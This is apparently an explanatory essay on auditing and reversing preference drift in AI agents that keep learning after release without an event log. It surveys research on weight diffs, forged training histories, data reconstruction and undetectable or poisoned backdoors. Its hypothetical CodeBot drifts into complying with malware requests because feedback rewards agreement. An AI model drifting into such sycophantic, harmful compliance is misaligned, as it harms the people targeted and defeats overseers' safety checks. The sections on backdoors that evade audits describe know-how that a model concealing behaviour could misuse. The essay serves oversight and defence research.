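# Auditing and rolling back changes in an AI agent's preferences when no record of its experiences is kept

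## How an agent's wants can change with no record of why

Most AI systems stop learning before release. The developer trains the system, fixes its internal numbers and then tests it. Some agents keep adjusting those numbers from their own experience after release, and some designs discard each experience once it has had its effect. Such an agent can acquire a new preference without leaving a record of why. A preference here means a stable disposition to favour some outcomes or actions over others, whether or not the agent has feelings. Auditors must then work out what changed, and why, from the numbers themselves, any saved copies of the agent and its behaviour. Rollback means returning the agent to an earlier state, or removing one change while keeping the rest.

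The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), an essay by Fazl Barez, describes an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. At release, CodeBot refuses to write malware and explains why. Its internal numbers then change slightly whenever programmers accept, reject or correct a suggestion. Some programmers object to refusals and say they work in security and need the code to test their own systems. Many are telling the truth, but others are just annoyed and want to finish their work. The updates favour whatever satisfies users, and complying after an objection usually satisfies them. Over thousands of interactions, the threshold for refusing shifts. After six months, CodeBot complies with requests it refused at launch, although nobody attacked it.

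Barez invented this case, and wrote in January 2026 that continual learning at scale had not reached the leading models. But a version of the loop already runs commercially. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a coding assistant whose developer updates it from user responses as often as every five hours.

### How a user's reply becomes a change in the agent

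A neural network consists of simple units joined by connections, and each connection has a number, called a weight, that sets how strongly one unit's activity influences another's. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them until the network produces useful outputs. *Teaching AI to learn*, an explainer from the AI news outlet Transformer, equates learning with this updating of weights. Knowledge and dispositions are stored in the same weights. As Barez points out, nothing separates the weights that make CodeBot safe from those that make it capable, so an update aimed at one can disturb the other.

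Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on new data. It often uses a reward, a number that scores each output, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. In a chat assistant, the score can come from the user's next message alone. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this. After each action by the agent, a second model reads what happened next and votes several times on whether the action succeeded (+1, 0 or −1). The majority vote becomes the reward. If the user has to ask again, that counts against the agent. If the reply contains a usable correction, the second model also condenses it into a hint, and training makes the agent more likely to produce the words it would have produced if it had seen the hint. The system runs a training step after every 16 samples.

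Wang and colleagues tried this on three simulated users: a student who wanted homework answers that did not look machine-written, a teaching assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted warm comments. Each session opened with a fixed message that omitted the user's preference, so the agent could satisfy it only by using what it had retained from earlier sessions. When the three users shared one model, the agent needed about 10 sessions on average before its opening replies met the preference three times in a row. This shows that a small amount of conversation can have a lasting effect, but the model was small and the preferences were shallow matters of style, so the figure doesn't indicate how fast a large assistant would give up a refusal. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* cites the student as an early case of bad incentives, because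 the reward trains the agent to help someone hide their use of AI.

Operators often avoid changing all the weights at once. A LoRA adapter is a small weight change that they store apart from the main weights. If W is one of the network's weight matrices, with d rows and k columns, the adapted network uses

W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d or k. Training leaves W alone and adjusts only B and A. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 with rank 16, that means about 131,000 trainable numbers in place of 16.8 million. The rank limits how complex the change can be. Transformer compares an adapter to a sticky note on a cookbook page, fine for amending a recipe but hopeless for turning the book into a motorcycle repair manual.

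*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) argues that imperfect human feedback can lead a model to put agreement ahead of factual accuracy, and that training on the feedback then amplifies the tendency. The evidence in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) is more mixed. In three collections of human preference judgements, the preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest margins often appeared where agreeing was the right thing to do. CodeBot's slide towards agreement is therefore a plausible but far from certain result of its feedback. Much depends on which users object and how often they are right.

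### What survives an update

Write θ(t) for all the agent's weights at step t, and e(t) for the event at that step, which comprises the input, the agent's output and the feedback. An online update, meaning a change to the weights made from experience while the agent is in use, is then

θ(t+1) = U(θ(t), e(t))

where U is the update rule, the procedure that turns an event into a change of weights. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, describe every system that learns after release in much this way, as an internal state that evolves with input, output and feedback. In the case that matters here, the agent computes θ(t+1) and then discards e(t). Reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) has a name for this arrangement: *streaming* learning, which *Squeezing More from the Stream* (2026) defines by experiences that are "processed individually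 and discarded immediately".

*Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning Finally Works* (Elsayed et al., 2024) gives a concrete example of an update rule U. Its agents compute an increment u(t) = δ(t)z(t), where δ(t) is the gap between the agent's estimate of future reward and what the latest event implied, and z(t) is a fading sum of recent gradients, which measure how each weight affected that estimate. The rule then scales the increment so that no weight can move by more than a fixed step size α, however surprising the event. A weight that has travelled a distance D must therefore have taken at least D/α updates to do it. An auditor could work out this minimum without any record of the events, but it reveals very little about the agent's past.

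After T steps, the overseer always has the current weights θ(T). If the starting weights θ(0) were also kept, the overseer can compute the weight diff, θ(T) − θ(0). There may also be checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at particular moments, but these are less certain to exist because *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* (2026) recommends treating checkpoints as evolving objects and abandoning numbered versions. The operator normally knows the update rule and its settings. Aggregate statistics can survive as well. For example, the agents of Elsayed and colleagues keep a running mean and variance for every input, a running scale for rewards, and a decaying maximum of recent update sizes. The overseer lacks an event log, which is a stored record of the individual experiences, rewards or examples that caused the updates.

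### Effect, cause and reversal

Suppose CodeBot's operator notices the new compliance in month six. The operator has to find out what the change does, what caused it and how to reverse it. Answering one of these questions may not answer the others, though people treat them as one question, perhaps because a good log would help with all three.

To learn what the change does, the operator can repeat the launch tests and vary them. The variations can check whether CodeBot now gives way to anyone who claims a professional reason or to anyone who sounds irritated, and whether it also abandons correct code when a user insists that the code is wrong. Thorough testing could describe the new disposition quite well and still reveal nothing about its provenance, meaning the experiences or data that produced it.

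The same behaviour could have come from honest security professionals, impatient developers, or a group that deliberately rewarded compliance. It could also have come from training unrelated to refusals, since Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that fine-tuning removes safety behaviour even when the data contain nothing harmful. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds two stranger possible causes. An agent might reason about a conflict between its goals and carry the conclusion into its weights, or dispositions might spread between copies of an agent that share updates. These causes call for different precautions, such as blocking some accounts or redesigning the reward, even if the resulting CodeBot is the same.

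Reversing the change can be easier than explaining it. If the operator kept the launch weights, restoring them ends the behaviour the same day, even though the cause is still unknown and the effects are only partly mapped. But restoring them also erases everything else CodeBot learned in six months, and the drift may well start again if the users and the reward stay the same.

Knowing what caused a shift does not reverse it. An engineer might find an old email proving that the shift began with one customer's feedback in one week of March. Every update since then has started from weights that the feedback had already changed, because θ(t) is an input to U. The operator therefore cannot recover the CodeBot that would have existed without the feedback by subtracting that week's change from the current weights.

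### Text memories and weight updates

Many assistants already seem to remember their users, but the problem is much milder for most of them. Pacchiardi and colleagues distinguish systems that adapt only within a conversation, systems that write to an external store, and systems whose parameters change. Consumer chat memory is the second kind. According to Transformer, when Claude recalls a fact about someone, it looks the fact up in a separate database, and its weights don't change.

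If CodeBot's drift had been stored as a written note that users who claim to work in security usually do, an overseer could search for the note, read it and delete it. A pattern in the weights can't be deleted this way, and Barez compares removing one to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* distinguishes legible updates from inscrutable ones, and bounded updates from unbounded ones, which let the agent drift arbitrarily far from the version its developer tested. The post treats both distinctions as matters of degree, which seems right. A LoRA adapter kept in its own file is as easy to remove as a note, but nobody can read it, and removing it also removes everything the agent learned through it.

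Storing memories as text also has weaknesses. Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that stored content biases what a system later retrieves and can reinforce itself, so deleting one note may leave behind others that the agent wrote under its influence. Notes also take up room in the model's input each time it runs. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, two text-memory systems needed about 15 sessions to match the simulated users' preferences. Weight updates also needed 15 when each of the three users had a separate model, but only 10 when they shared one. On these figures, the advantage of weight updates came from pooling users, which also blends their influence into a single set of weights.

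### Why test results expire

A safety test examines one set of weights, so if the weights never change, the result holds until the next release. Barez says CodeBot's evaluation has a half-life, because each interaction may move the model further from the one tested. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) similarly notes that benchmark reports, red-team reviews (in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour) and outside sign-offs all apply to one set of weights. It considers the loss of this certification, more than computing time, the main limit on learning after release.

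In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat with ordinary LoRA on medicine, then law, then programming, using 5,000 examples for each. A composite safety score covering refusals, truthfulness and bias fell from 91.4 to 43.6, and a second model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, lost about as much. Llama-2's score on the three subjects rose from 38.2 to 62.7, while its score on a general knowledge test fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. An operator who tracked only usefulness would have thought the model was improving. Llama-2 is an old and small model, and three rounds of deliberate fine-tuning differ from six months of tiny updates, so the size of the drop may not carry over to a system like CodeBot.

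Repeated testing is the obvious remedy, but if CodeBot learns from every interaction, it also learns from the tests and may come to pass them without becoming safer. Pacchiardi and colleagues would prevent this by switching learning off during each test, in a simulated environment. However, they consider a full test after every update infeasible for a general-purpose system that adapts often and separately to each user. Repeated measurements are also noisy. Fraser and colleagues found surprising variance in safety results after seemingly inconsequential changes to the fine-tuning set-up.

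### Why anyone would build one without a log

An agent needs to learn after release to keep up with new information and corrections. A CodeBot frozen in January has no information about a software library published in March, and it repeats the same mistake after a hundred corrections. Elsayed and colleagues cite privacy and limits on memory, computation and communication as reasons to keep no log. Conventional methods may store hundreds of thousands or even millions of past steps, often including images, which is too much for a small robot or a home device. One of the team's agents learned the video game Pong from the screen image on a microcontroller. Old experience can also mislead an agent once conditions change. When the team repeatedly altered the floor friction under a simulated robot, their streaming agent kept recovering, and the two standard methods that learn from stored experience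 could not match it.

This way of learning has only recently become workable with deep networks. When Elsayed and colleagues removed stored experience from standard algorithms, performance across 58 Atari games and 50 control tasks fell close to that of random play, and recovered only with their new method. *Squeezing More from the Stream* notes that learning is still wasteful because the agent uses each experience once and then discards it. These demonstrations involve games and robots, but the operator of a language-model assistant can also end up without a record of its experiences by training it on a batch of conversations and then deleting them to keep a privacy promise or meet a legal duty.

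## What the final weights can and cannot prove about the agent's history

Take an agent with one preference, held in one weight w. The weight starts at 0, and each reward r pulls it halfway towards r:

w ← w + 0.5(r − w)

The agent receives two rewards and keeps no record of either. If the rewards were 1 and 1, the weight went from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. If they were 0 and 1.5, the weight stayed at 0 and then rose to 0.75. An auditor who finds 0.75 cannot tell which pair the agent received, because both pairs produce the same final weight.

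The weight rose by 0.75 either way, but without knowing which rewards caused the rise, the overseers can't determine the right reversal. Suppose they want to undo the influence of the first reward. If the agent received 1 and then 1, it would have ended at 0.5 without the first reward, so they should lower the weight by 0.25. If it received 0 and then 1.5, it would have ended at 0.75 without the first reward, so they should leave the weight alone.

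A single checkpoint saved between the two rewards is enough to tell the two possible histories apart. It holds either 0.5 or 0, and the auditor can run the update rule backwards to recover the second reward. That reward equals the checkpoint's weight plus twice the change that followed, so it is 1 if the checkpoint holds 0.5 and 1.5 if it holds 0.

Outside knowledge about the rewards can help nearly as much. After two rewards the weight is 0.25r₁ + 0.5r₂, so infinitely many pairs end at 0.75 (all those with r₁ + 2r₂ = 3). If the auditor knows that no reward can exceed 1, only (1, 1) remains. If every reward is either 0 or 1, the weight's binary digits give the whole sequence, latest reward first (0.75 is 0.11 in binary), up to the limit of the computer's precision.

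### Why different experiences can leave the same weights

Different data can produce the same fitted model. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, points out that the data points (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the line y = x, and so do (1, 1) and (2, 2), so nobody can recover the points from the line alone. An attacker can hope to recover only the summary of the data that the fitting procedure used. For a simple statistical model that estimates an average, that summary is the number of data points and their total. A model that fits a curve using x and x² exposes more, including sums of powers of x up to the fourth. As a rule, models that extract more features reveal more about their data, and larger datasets are harder to reconstruct.

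Wynne also counts approximate recovery as success. An attacker who reconstructs plausible images of cats and dogs, but not the actual training photographs, has still learned what kind of data the model was trained on. Knowing the kind of data could be very useful in CodeBot's case, because evidence that its updates came largely from people claiming to work in security would suggest a cause, even if no individual session could be recovered.

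If CodeBot never sees account names, two accounts that send the same message, get the same reply and give the same feedback produce the same update from the same starting weights. No analysis of the weights can therefore show which account caused the change.

A large network can store far more about its past than a single weight can, but its capacity is finite. The LoRA adapter described earlier has 131,072 adjustable numbers. Suppose each takes 16 bits, and the agent reads text made from 65,536 possible word fragments, which also take 16 bits each. There are then exactly as many possible adapters as possible texts of 131,072 fragments, roughly the length of a novel. Once the agent has learned from more text than that, some different texts must produce the same adapter. The count includes gibberish, so it doesn't show that two *sensible* histories would produce the same adapter.

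### Forging a training history

Research on machine unlearning, the removal of specific training data's influence from a model, gives a more practical reason for doubt. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) asked how a company could prove that it had honoured a request to delete someone's data. They imagined a complete log containing every checkpoint and the examples used to produce the next one. A checker reruns each step and accepts the log if every result is within a small tolerance ε of the next recorded checkpoint.

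A forging map turns a valid log for one dataset into a valid log for another by keeping every checkpoint and replacing the examples. If the new dataset leaves out the data of the person who asked for deletion, the company can present a log in which that data never appeared, without having changed the model.

This is possible because a training step normally uses a minibatch, a small group of examples, and moves the weights by the average of the changes that the individual examples call for. Averages over large groups tend to be alike. If the steps for individual examples have total variance σ², the average over b examples has variance σ²/b. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that a minibatch's step lies at least ε from the mean is then at most

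σ²/(bε²)

If two minibatches each produce a step within ε of the mean step, the two steps are within 2ε of each other. With a large enough minibatch size b, a forger can make them almost equal.

Thudi and colleagues tried this on LeNet-5, a small network, trained on MNIST handwritten digits. They picked training steps that had used a particular image, drew random minibatches from the other images, and kept the one that came closest to reproducing each step. With minibatches of 1,000 images, the error was about 10⁻⁶, and it stayed below 10⁻⁴ even when they drew only from a pool of 1,000 images, a sixtieth of the dataset.

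They concluded that neither the final weights nor the full series of checkpoints can establish whether a model learned from a given example. They argue that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm used, so an auditor has to verify that the operator ran it. The same reasoning undermines attempts to blame a model's failures on particular data, unless something about the training process rules out forgery. In response, *Proof of Unlearning* (Weng, Yao and colleagues, 2022) proposes a design in which a protected area of the processor certifies which data trained which part of the model. An operator has to install such a system before the learning starts, so it cannot help with a change that has already happened.

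Among agents that learn while in use, the averaging argument is weakest for one that updates on a single event at a time, because b is then 1. The assistant built by Wang and colleagues trains on 16 samples at once, which is also far below 1,000. But an overseer who has only the first and last weights is worse off than the checker in the forging experiment, because a false history then has to match only the final weights, and its errors along the way can cancel out.

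### How rare a convincing forgery is

Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, studied forging by asking how much of the space of possible data would work as a substitute for a target example. They considered all the data points whose gradients, meaning the directions in which they push the weights, match the target's to within ε. In linear regression, the exact matches lie along curves, so there are infinitely many of them, but they take up no volume, just as a line takes up no area.

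For smooth models in general, and under some regularity conditions, they proved that the volume of near-matches shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d−r)/2)

where d is the number of dimensions of a data point and r is, roughly, the number of directions in which the point can move with little effect on the gradient. With d − r = 100 and ε = 0.01, this factor is 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Someone drawing data at random would never stumble on a match.

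These results don't contradict the successful forgeries, because the assumptions differ. Thudi and colleagues allow the checker some tolerance and let the forger average over large minibatches from the same source as the original data. Dixit and colleagues assume that the data are spread smoothly rather than concentrated on a few points, and that the substitute is sampled at random. A forger who solves for a match can still find one, though Dixit and colleagues expect a statistical test to detect such data as unusual.

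Whether a forgery passes also depends on how strict the checker is. Dixit and colleagues report that Suliman and colleagues found forged batches typically introduce larger errors than the harmless randomness of training does. A strict enough checker might therefore reject an error that Thudi and colleagues count as small. Baluta and colleagues found exact forgery unrealistic because tiny rounding differences grow as training continues.

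The smoothness assumption fits conversations poorly. Text is discrete, so volume in a continuous space is a bad guide to how many reasonable sentences would push the weights in nearly the same direction. Text is also repetitive. If a hundred users tell CodeBot "I'm authorised to test this system" in otherwise identical sessions, those events are all the same data point, and a forger can swap any of them for another without error.

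Dixit and colleagues also built an example in which a single event determines the final weight. A model with one weight has two resting places, near −2 and 2, and starts almost exactly between them before making 20 updates. It settles at −2 if the first data point is −0.5 and at 2 if the first data point is 0.2, even when the other 19 points are the same. Correcting for that first event would mean moving the weight to the opposite side, whereas in the agent at the start of this section, every later reward halves the influence of an earlier one. They also analyzed bowl-shaped problems with a single resting place, where, under certain conditions, replacing an event with one that has a similar gradient leaves the final weights almost unchanged.

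### When the weights do contain the training examples

Some trained networks nevertheless reveal part of their training data. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) recovered recognisable training images from the weights alone, without checkpoints or a log.

Their networks sorted images into two classes, such as animals and vehicles. If training continues long after such a network gets every training image right, its weights keep growing but their overall direction settles down. Earlier theorists had proved that, for certain networks, this direction satisfies the optimality conditions of a particular problem: find the smallest weights that classify every example correctly with some room to spare. Mathematicians call these the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker, or KKT, conditions. The important one here is

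θ = Σ λᵢ yᵢ ∇Φ(θ; xᵢ)

θ stands for all the weights, suitably scaled, and xᵢ for the i-th training image. The label yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the image's class. Φ is the network's output, and ∇Φ measures how that output responds to each weight. The multiplier λᵢ, which is never negative, is the strength of each image's contribution.

The attacker has θ and can calculate Φ, so only the images and their multipliers are unknown. Haim and colleagues started with random guesses for the images, calculated the right-hand side, and repeatedly adjusted the guesses to bring it closer to θ. Each weight gives one equation. Their network for 32-by-32-pixel colour images had about 4.1 million weights, and its 500 training images contained about 1.5 million pixel values, so there were more equations than unknowns. In a toy version with 20 points on a circle, the method recovered all 20, with some noise.

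The recovery is partial even in favourable cases. The multiplier is zero for any image that the network classifies by more than the minimum margin, so only the borderline images contribute to the equation. Because the equation is a sum, it also contains no information about order, so an auditor could recover an image perfectly and still not know when the network learned from it.

Even with more equations than unknowns, the answer may not be unique. *No Prior, No Leakage* (Refael, Smorodinsky et al., 2025) proves that infinitely many other datasets can satisfy the same conditions. In the simplest networks, an attacker can split one training point into two, one on either side of it, and divide its multiplier between them so that their combined contribution equals the original. This works if both new points activate the same units and receive the same classification. The attacker can also merge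 two suitable points into one. If the true data leave some directions of the input space unused, the alternative datasets can lie arbitrarily far from the true data.

The attack depends on knowledge of the kind that singled out (1, 1) earlier. Haim and colleagues used the fact that pixel values lie within a fixed range. When Refael and colleagues gave the attacker starting guesses of different sizes, every run satisfied the equations about equally well, but the quality of the reconstructions varied greatly. They also trained networks on colour images after adding a constant to every pixel, and gave the attacker no information about the shift. With a shift of 0.5, the attack recovered only vague traces of some images, and with a shift of 5 it failed entirely.

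Later work has extended the method but has not changed these conclusions much. *Reconstructing Training Data from Multiclass Neural Networks* (2023) covers networks with more than two classes and up to 5,000 training images, five times the earlier maximum. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) reports better reconstructions from wider networks in a test with 100 data points. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) describes the theory of the KKT method as incomplete and notes that networks trained on fewer examples are more vulnerable to reconstruction.

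Large language models lack most of the conditions that make the attack work. An attacker can adjust a pixel slightly and check whether the equation improves, but words can't be adjusted by small amounts, so this search has no direct equivalent for text. The theorem also excludes networks with skip connections, which carry signals past some layers, and standard language models use these throughout. Haim and colleagues ran their networks through the entire training set a million times, until the error was almost zero, whereas a large model may be trained on most of its text only a few times. Refael and colleagues leave language models to future work, partly because developers train them with different optimisation methods. However, researchers have extracted training text from language models in other ways, such as having them complete sentences.

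The KKT equation describes a network that has converged on all its training data. An agent that learns continuously, using each event only once, never converges on its earlier conversations, so there is no reason to expect the equation to hold for them. The method suits an operator who trains a small model thoroughly on one batch of data and then deletes the batch.

### Hidden behaviour that no efficient audit can find

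In all these cases, the auditor at least knew what the change did. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) showed that an auditor may be unable to find out even that. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by slightly altering its input. In the paper's example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans, and the company could then sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval.

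"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" proves that any classifier can be given a backdoor that is hidden from auditors who can only submit inputs and observe outputs. Without the backdoor's secret key, no efficient auditor of this kind can find an input on which the doctored model and the original differ. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, which is the basic assumption of modern cryptography. An auditor who could read the weights might still notice the added machinery, because this construction does not hide it.

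Another theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues shows that even an auditor with the architecture, all the weights and the training data has no efficient way to distinguish a backdoored network from an honestly trained one. But the proof covers only networks with a single hidden layer whose units have randomly chosen weights, and only cases where a dishonest trainer controls the random choices. It also assumes that certain mathematical problems, some of them used in cryptography, are hard. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept because practitioners normally go on to train the random starting weights. The paper leaves open whether these backdoors can survive that training.

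The stronger theorem therefore doesn't apply to CodeBot, or to any agent whose preferences drifted by accident. The theorem rules out a general-purpose audit that could examine the weights of any network and certify that nothing is hidden in them. An event log wouldn't make such an audit possible, because the auditor in the theorem already has the training data.

Reversal is sometimes possible even when detection is not. Goldwasser and colleagues analyse a defence that averages a model's outputs over many copies of each input, each with a little random noise added. This neutralises any backdoor that relies on input changes smaller than the noise, and the defender doesn't need to know whether one exists. An attacker who uses larger changes can defeat it.

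Hidden rules that a model learns from data are less secure. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples installs a hidden rule, a defender can learn the rule by running the same procedure on equally many examples, each marked according to whether it triggers the hidden behaviour. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for such a defender to learn.

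Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers as inputs. When the trigger depended on one secret position in the list, the attackers' models followed the rule on new lists with 86 to 94% accuracy, and the defenders recovered the rule with 85 to 93% accuracy. When the trigger mixed all 16 positions using a random key, both sides did no better than chance.

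This is encouraging for anyone worried about users who teach an agent a secret rule through their feedback, but the proof doesn't fully cover that case. It requires the training inputs to come from the same distribution as the inputs on which the backdoor later operates, whereas users choose their own inputs. The defender also needs marked examples, which an operator who discards events no longer has. Kaneko tried replacing them with a search method that uses the altered model to suggest likely triggers. For triggers of one or two text strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. For three to eight strings it needed roughly three times as many, and for ten strings most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. These results apply to recovering a rule the defender already suspects, not to discovering that a backdoor exists.

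### What extra knowledge buys

The agent with one weight shows how much the auditor learns from each additional piece of information. In every row below, the auditor finds a final weight of 0.75, and each row adds to what the auditor knows in the rows above it.

| The auditor also knows | What follows |
|---|---|
| Nothing else | The weight may not have changed at all. It could also have started at 3 and fallen after two rewards of 0. |
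| The starting weight was 0 | The weight rose by 0.75, for unknown reasons. |
| The update rule | The rewards satisfy one equation, but their number is unknown. A single reward of 1.5 would fit. |
| There were two updates | r₁ + 2r₂ = 3, which still allows infinitely many pairs. |
| The weight after the first update | Both rewards, exactly. |

In a real network, the starting weights let the auditor separate what the agent learned in use from what it already contained. They can also help the auditor reconstruct training data. *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (2025) describes an attack by Loo and colleagues that uses the weights from before and after training. The attack applies to networks whose weights change little during training, as may happen in light fine-tuning. Refael and colleagues caution that the attack's theoretical guarantee assumes an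 infinitely wide network and data lying exactly on a sphere.

The update rule is useful only if the auditor also has any internal quantities it depends on. In Elsayed and colleagues' agents, two consecutive copies of the weights would show the size of a step, but the auditor would also need the fading sum of gradients to work out how much of the step came from the latest event.

An auditor who knows the number of updates can sometimes infer what kind of history a weight had, even when the events themselves can't be recovered. Suppose again that the update rule caps each step at α, and that a weight has moved a distance D in T updates. If D is close to Tα, nearly every update must have moved the weight in the same direction by nearly α, which suggests a steady drift and means that a few unusual events can't be the whole explanation. If D is much smaller than Tα, the auditor can't tell whether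 the change came from a handful of large updates or from thousands that mostly cancelled out.

Checkpoints help most when they are close together. If the auditor has copies from just before and just after a single event, there are millions of equations and only one event to find. Accidental matches are rare, so a candidate that reproduces the step very closely is probably the true event or a near-duplicate of it. However, commercial systems seldom update on one event at a time. The coding assistant described by Jackson and colleagues learns from many users' responses in each update, so even copies saved before and after every update would narrow the search only to a batch of users.

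## Recovering training data from a weight change

Most methods for inferring a model's training data come from privacy research, which treats them as attacks. An overseer without an event log can use them to investigate a weight change, and has some advantages over an attacker, such as knowing the update rule and being able to train comparison models with it. The result may be the exact words of a training example, a guess about its subject, or a set of unrelated texts that would have changed the model in a similar way.

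### Finding texts with the same effect

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that chooses texts from a public collection instead of composing them, because words can't be adjusted gradually as pixels can. SELECT needs the weights before and after fine-tuning, θ(0) and θ(T), but no examples of the training data.

The fine-tuned model first labels every text in the collection. For example, a model trained to sort news articles into four topics assigns one of those topics to each text, even if none fits well. SELECT needs these labels because a training step depends on both the text and the answer the model should give.

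The auditor then calculates how each text would move the starting weights. Training reduces a loss ℓ, which measures the model's error, by moving the weights in the direction −∇ℓ. A text x therefore gets a high score if its step points the same way as the weight diff:

s(x) = −∇ℓ(x; θ(0)) · (θ(T) − θ(0))

The highest-scoring texts tend to be similar to each other. Suppose fine-tuning raised two weights by 1 each, and every sports article in the collection would move them by (1, 0) and every business article by (0, 0.9). Sports articles would score 1 and business articles 0.9, so the top two texts would both be about sports, and together they would leave the second weight unchanged. SELECT instead adds one text at a time, choosing the one that brings the direction of the combined step closest to that of the weight diff. After one sports article, it would pick a business article, for a combined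 step of (1, 0.9).

(The formula printed in the paper omits the minus sign and just adds up the scores, which taken literally would pick the same texts as ranking them one by one. The paper's description in words fits the version given here, and so do its results, in which the two approaches perform very differently.)

Gradients change as the weights move, so a text that fits the start of training may not fit the end. Morris and colleagues have no intermediate checkpoints, so they substitute evenly spaced points on the straight line from θ(0) to θ(T) and measure each text's fit at every point. Real training rarely follows a straight line, so an operator with a few real checkpoints could probably do better. To save memory, Morris and colleagues calculate gradients only for the network's last layer and compress each one to 4,096 numbers by multiplying it by a random matrix. By the Johnson–Lindenstrauss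 lemma, this random projection is very likely to approximately preserve the scores.

The main test used GPT-2 medium, an old model with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on 10,000 examples. SELECT chose 1,000 of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, and a fresh copy of the original model was trained on them. On AG News, a set of news articles in four topics, the copy reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65.6% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real training data. Choosing the highest-scoring passages instead gave only 48%.

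SELECT thus closed almost two-thirds of the gap between random and real data on AG News, but it did less well elsewhere. On DBPedia, which has 14 categories, it reached 60%, against 40% for random passages and 88% for the real data. On IMDB film reviews, which the model had to classify as positive or negative, it reached 64%, against 55% for random passages and 81% for the real data.

The labels explain much of this success. Random passages labelled by the fine-tuned model recover most of the skill on AG News, where guessing among the four topics would give 25% accuracy. An auditor could get those labels by running the fine-tuned model, without needing the starting weights.

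### Why the same effect is not the same source

Morris and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models to predict ordinary web text. They measured success by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. On the 3-billion-parameter model, SELECT's texts gave a perplexity of 2.30, compared with 3.31 for random texts and 2.01 for the real data. On the 1-billion-parameter model, SELECT reached 2.61, but choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity did almost as well, at 2.63.

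The selected texts were nevertheless hardly more like the real data than random ones. Morris and colleagues measured similarity by optimal transport, which represents each text as a point based on its meaning and calculates how far one set of points must move to match the other. For the larger Llama model, the distance was 1.329 for SELECT and 1.331 for random texts. Ranking texts by score also gave 1.329, with a poor perplexity of 9.93. In a separate check of the measure, the team replaced the selected texts with real training examples, and the distance fell to 0.685.

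Morris and colleagues suggest that the public collection already resembled the training data, which would leave little room for improvement. This is hard to assess because the paper gives conflicting accounts of which collection was public and which was the training data. Even on AG News, where SELECT affected accuracy more, the distance fell only from 1.11 to 1.07.

SELECT therefore finds data that would have the same effect on the model, which may not be the data that caused the change. In another test on AG News, selecting from Wikipedia gave 79.2% accuracy and selecting from AG News itself gave 81.8%, so good results are weak evidence that the auditor has searched the right source. If SELECT examined CodeBot's weight diff and returned forum posts about security testing, the posts would be a useful clue about what the change does, but impatient developers could still have caused it. Different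 histories can lead from the same starting weights to the same final weights, and SELECT would return the same list for each.

The results might be more informative if the collection contained real training examples. Morris and colleagues mixed them in at proportions from about 10% to 90%, and both accuracy and similarity improved as the proportion rose. But a random selection would also contain more real examples at higher proportions, and they don't report how many of SELECT's choices were real.

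### Identifying the subject of the training data

Sometimes it would be enough to recover the general subject of the training data. Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, trained 36 LoRA adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, on 18 public datasets. The datasets covered medicine, computer code, mathematics, languages other than English, and creative writing. All but one of the adapters learned from the same amount of text, so that the amount would not reveal the subject. Rane then tested whether a simple classifier could identify the subject of adapters from a dataset it had never encountered. For example, after learning from adapters trained on three medical datasets, the classifier had to recognise the subject of an adapter trained on a different set of medical questions.

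The classifier could use one of three kinds of evidence, and guessing would have been right 20% of the time:

- From the weights, it was right 42% of the time.
- From activations, the internal signals that a model produces as it processes an input, it was right 61% of the time.
- From the model's written replies, it was right 64% of the time.

Rane collected the activations and replies using 200 bland prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine", so that the prompts would not suggest a subject.

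Rane had predicted that the weights would be the most revealing. They may contain more than this experiment found, because Rane measured the size of the changes but little about their direction. The results are also uncertain because there were only 18 datasets. A 95% interval that treats each dataset as a unit runs from 19% to 64% for the weights, so their advantage over guessing could be luck.

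When given activations, the classifier mistook four of the eight medical adapters for creative-writing adapters and three of the eight creative-writing adapters for medical ones, perhaps because both subjects consist of English prose. When given written replies, it most often confused code with mathematics. The weight measurements also depended on the adapter's rank, and when Rane raised the rank from 16 to 64, the classifier using those measurements labelled all five new adapters medical.

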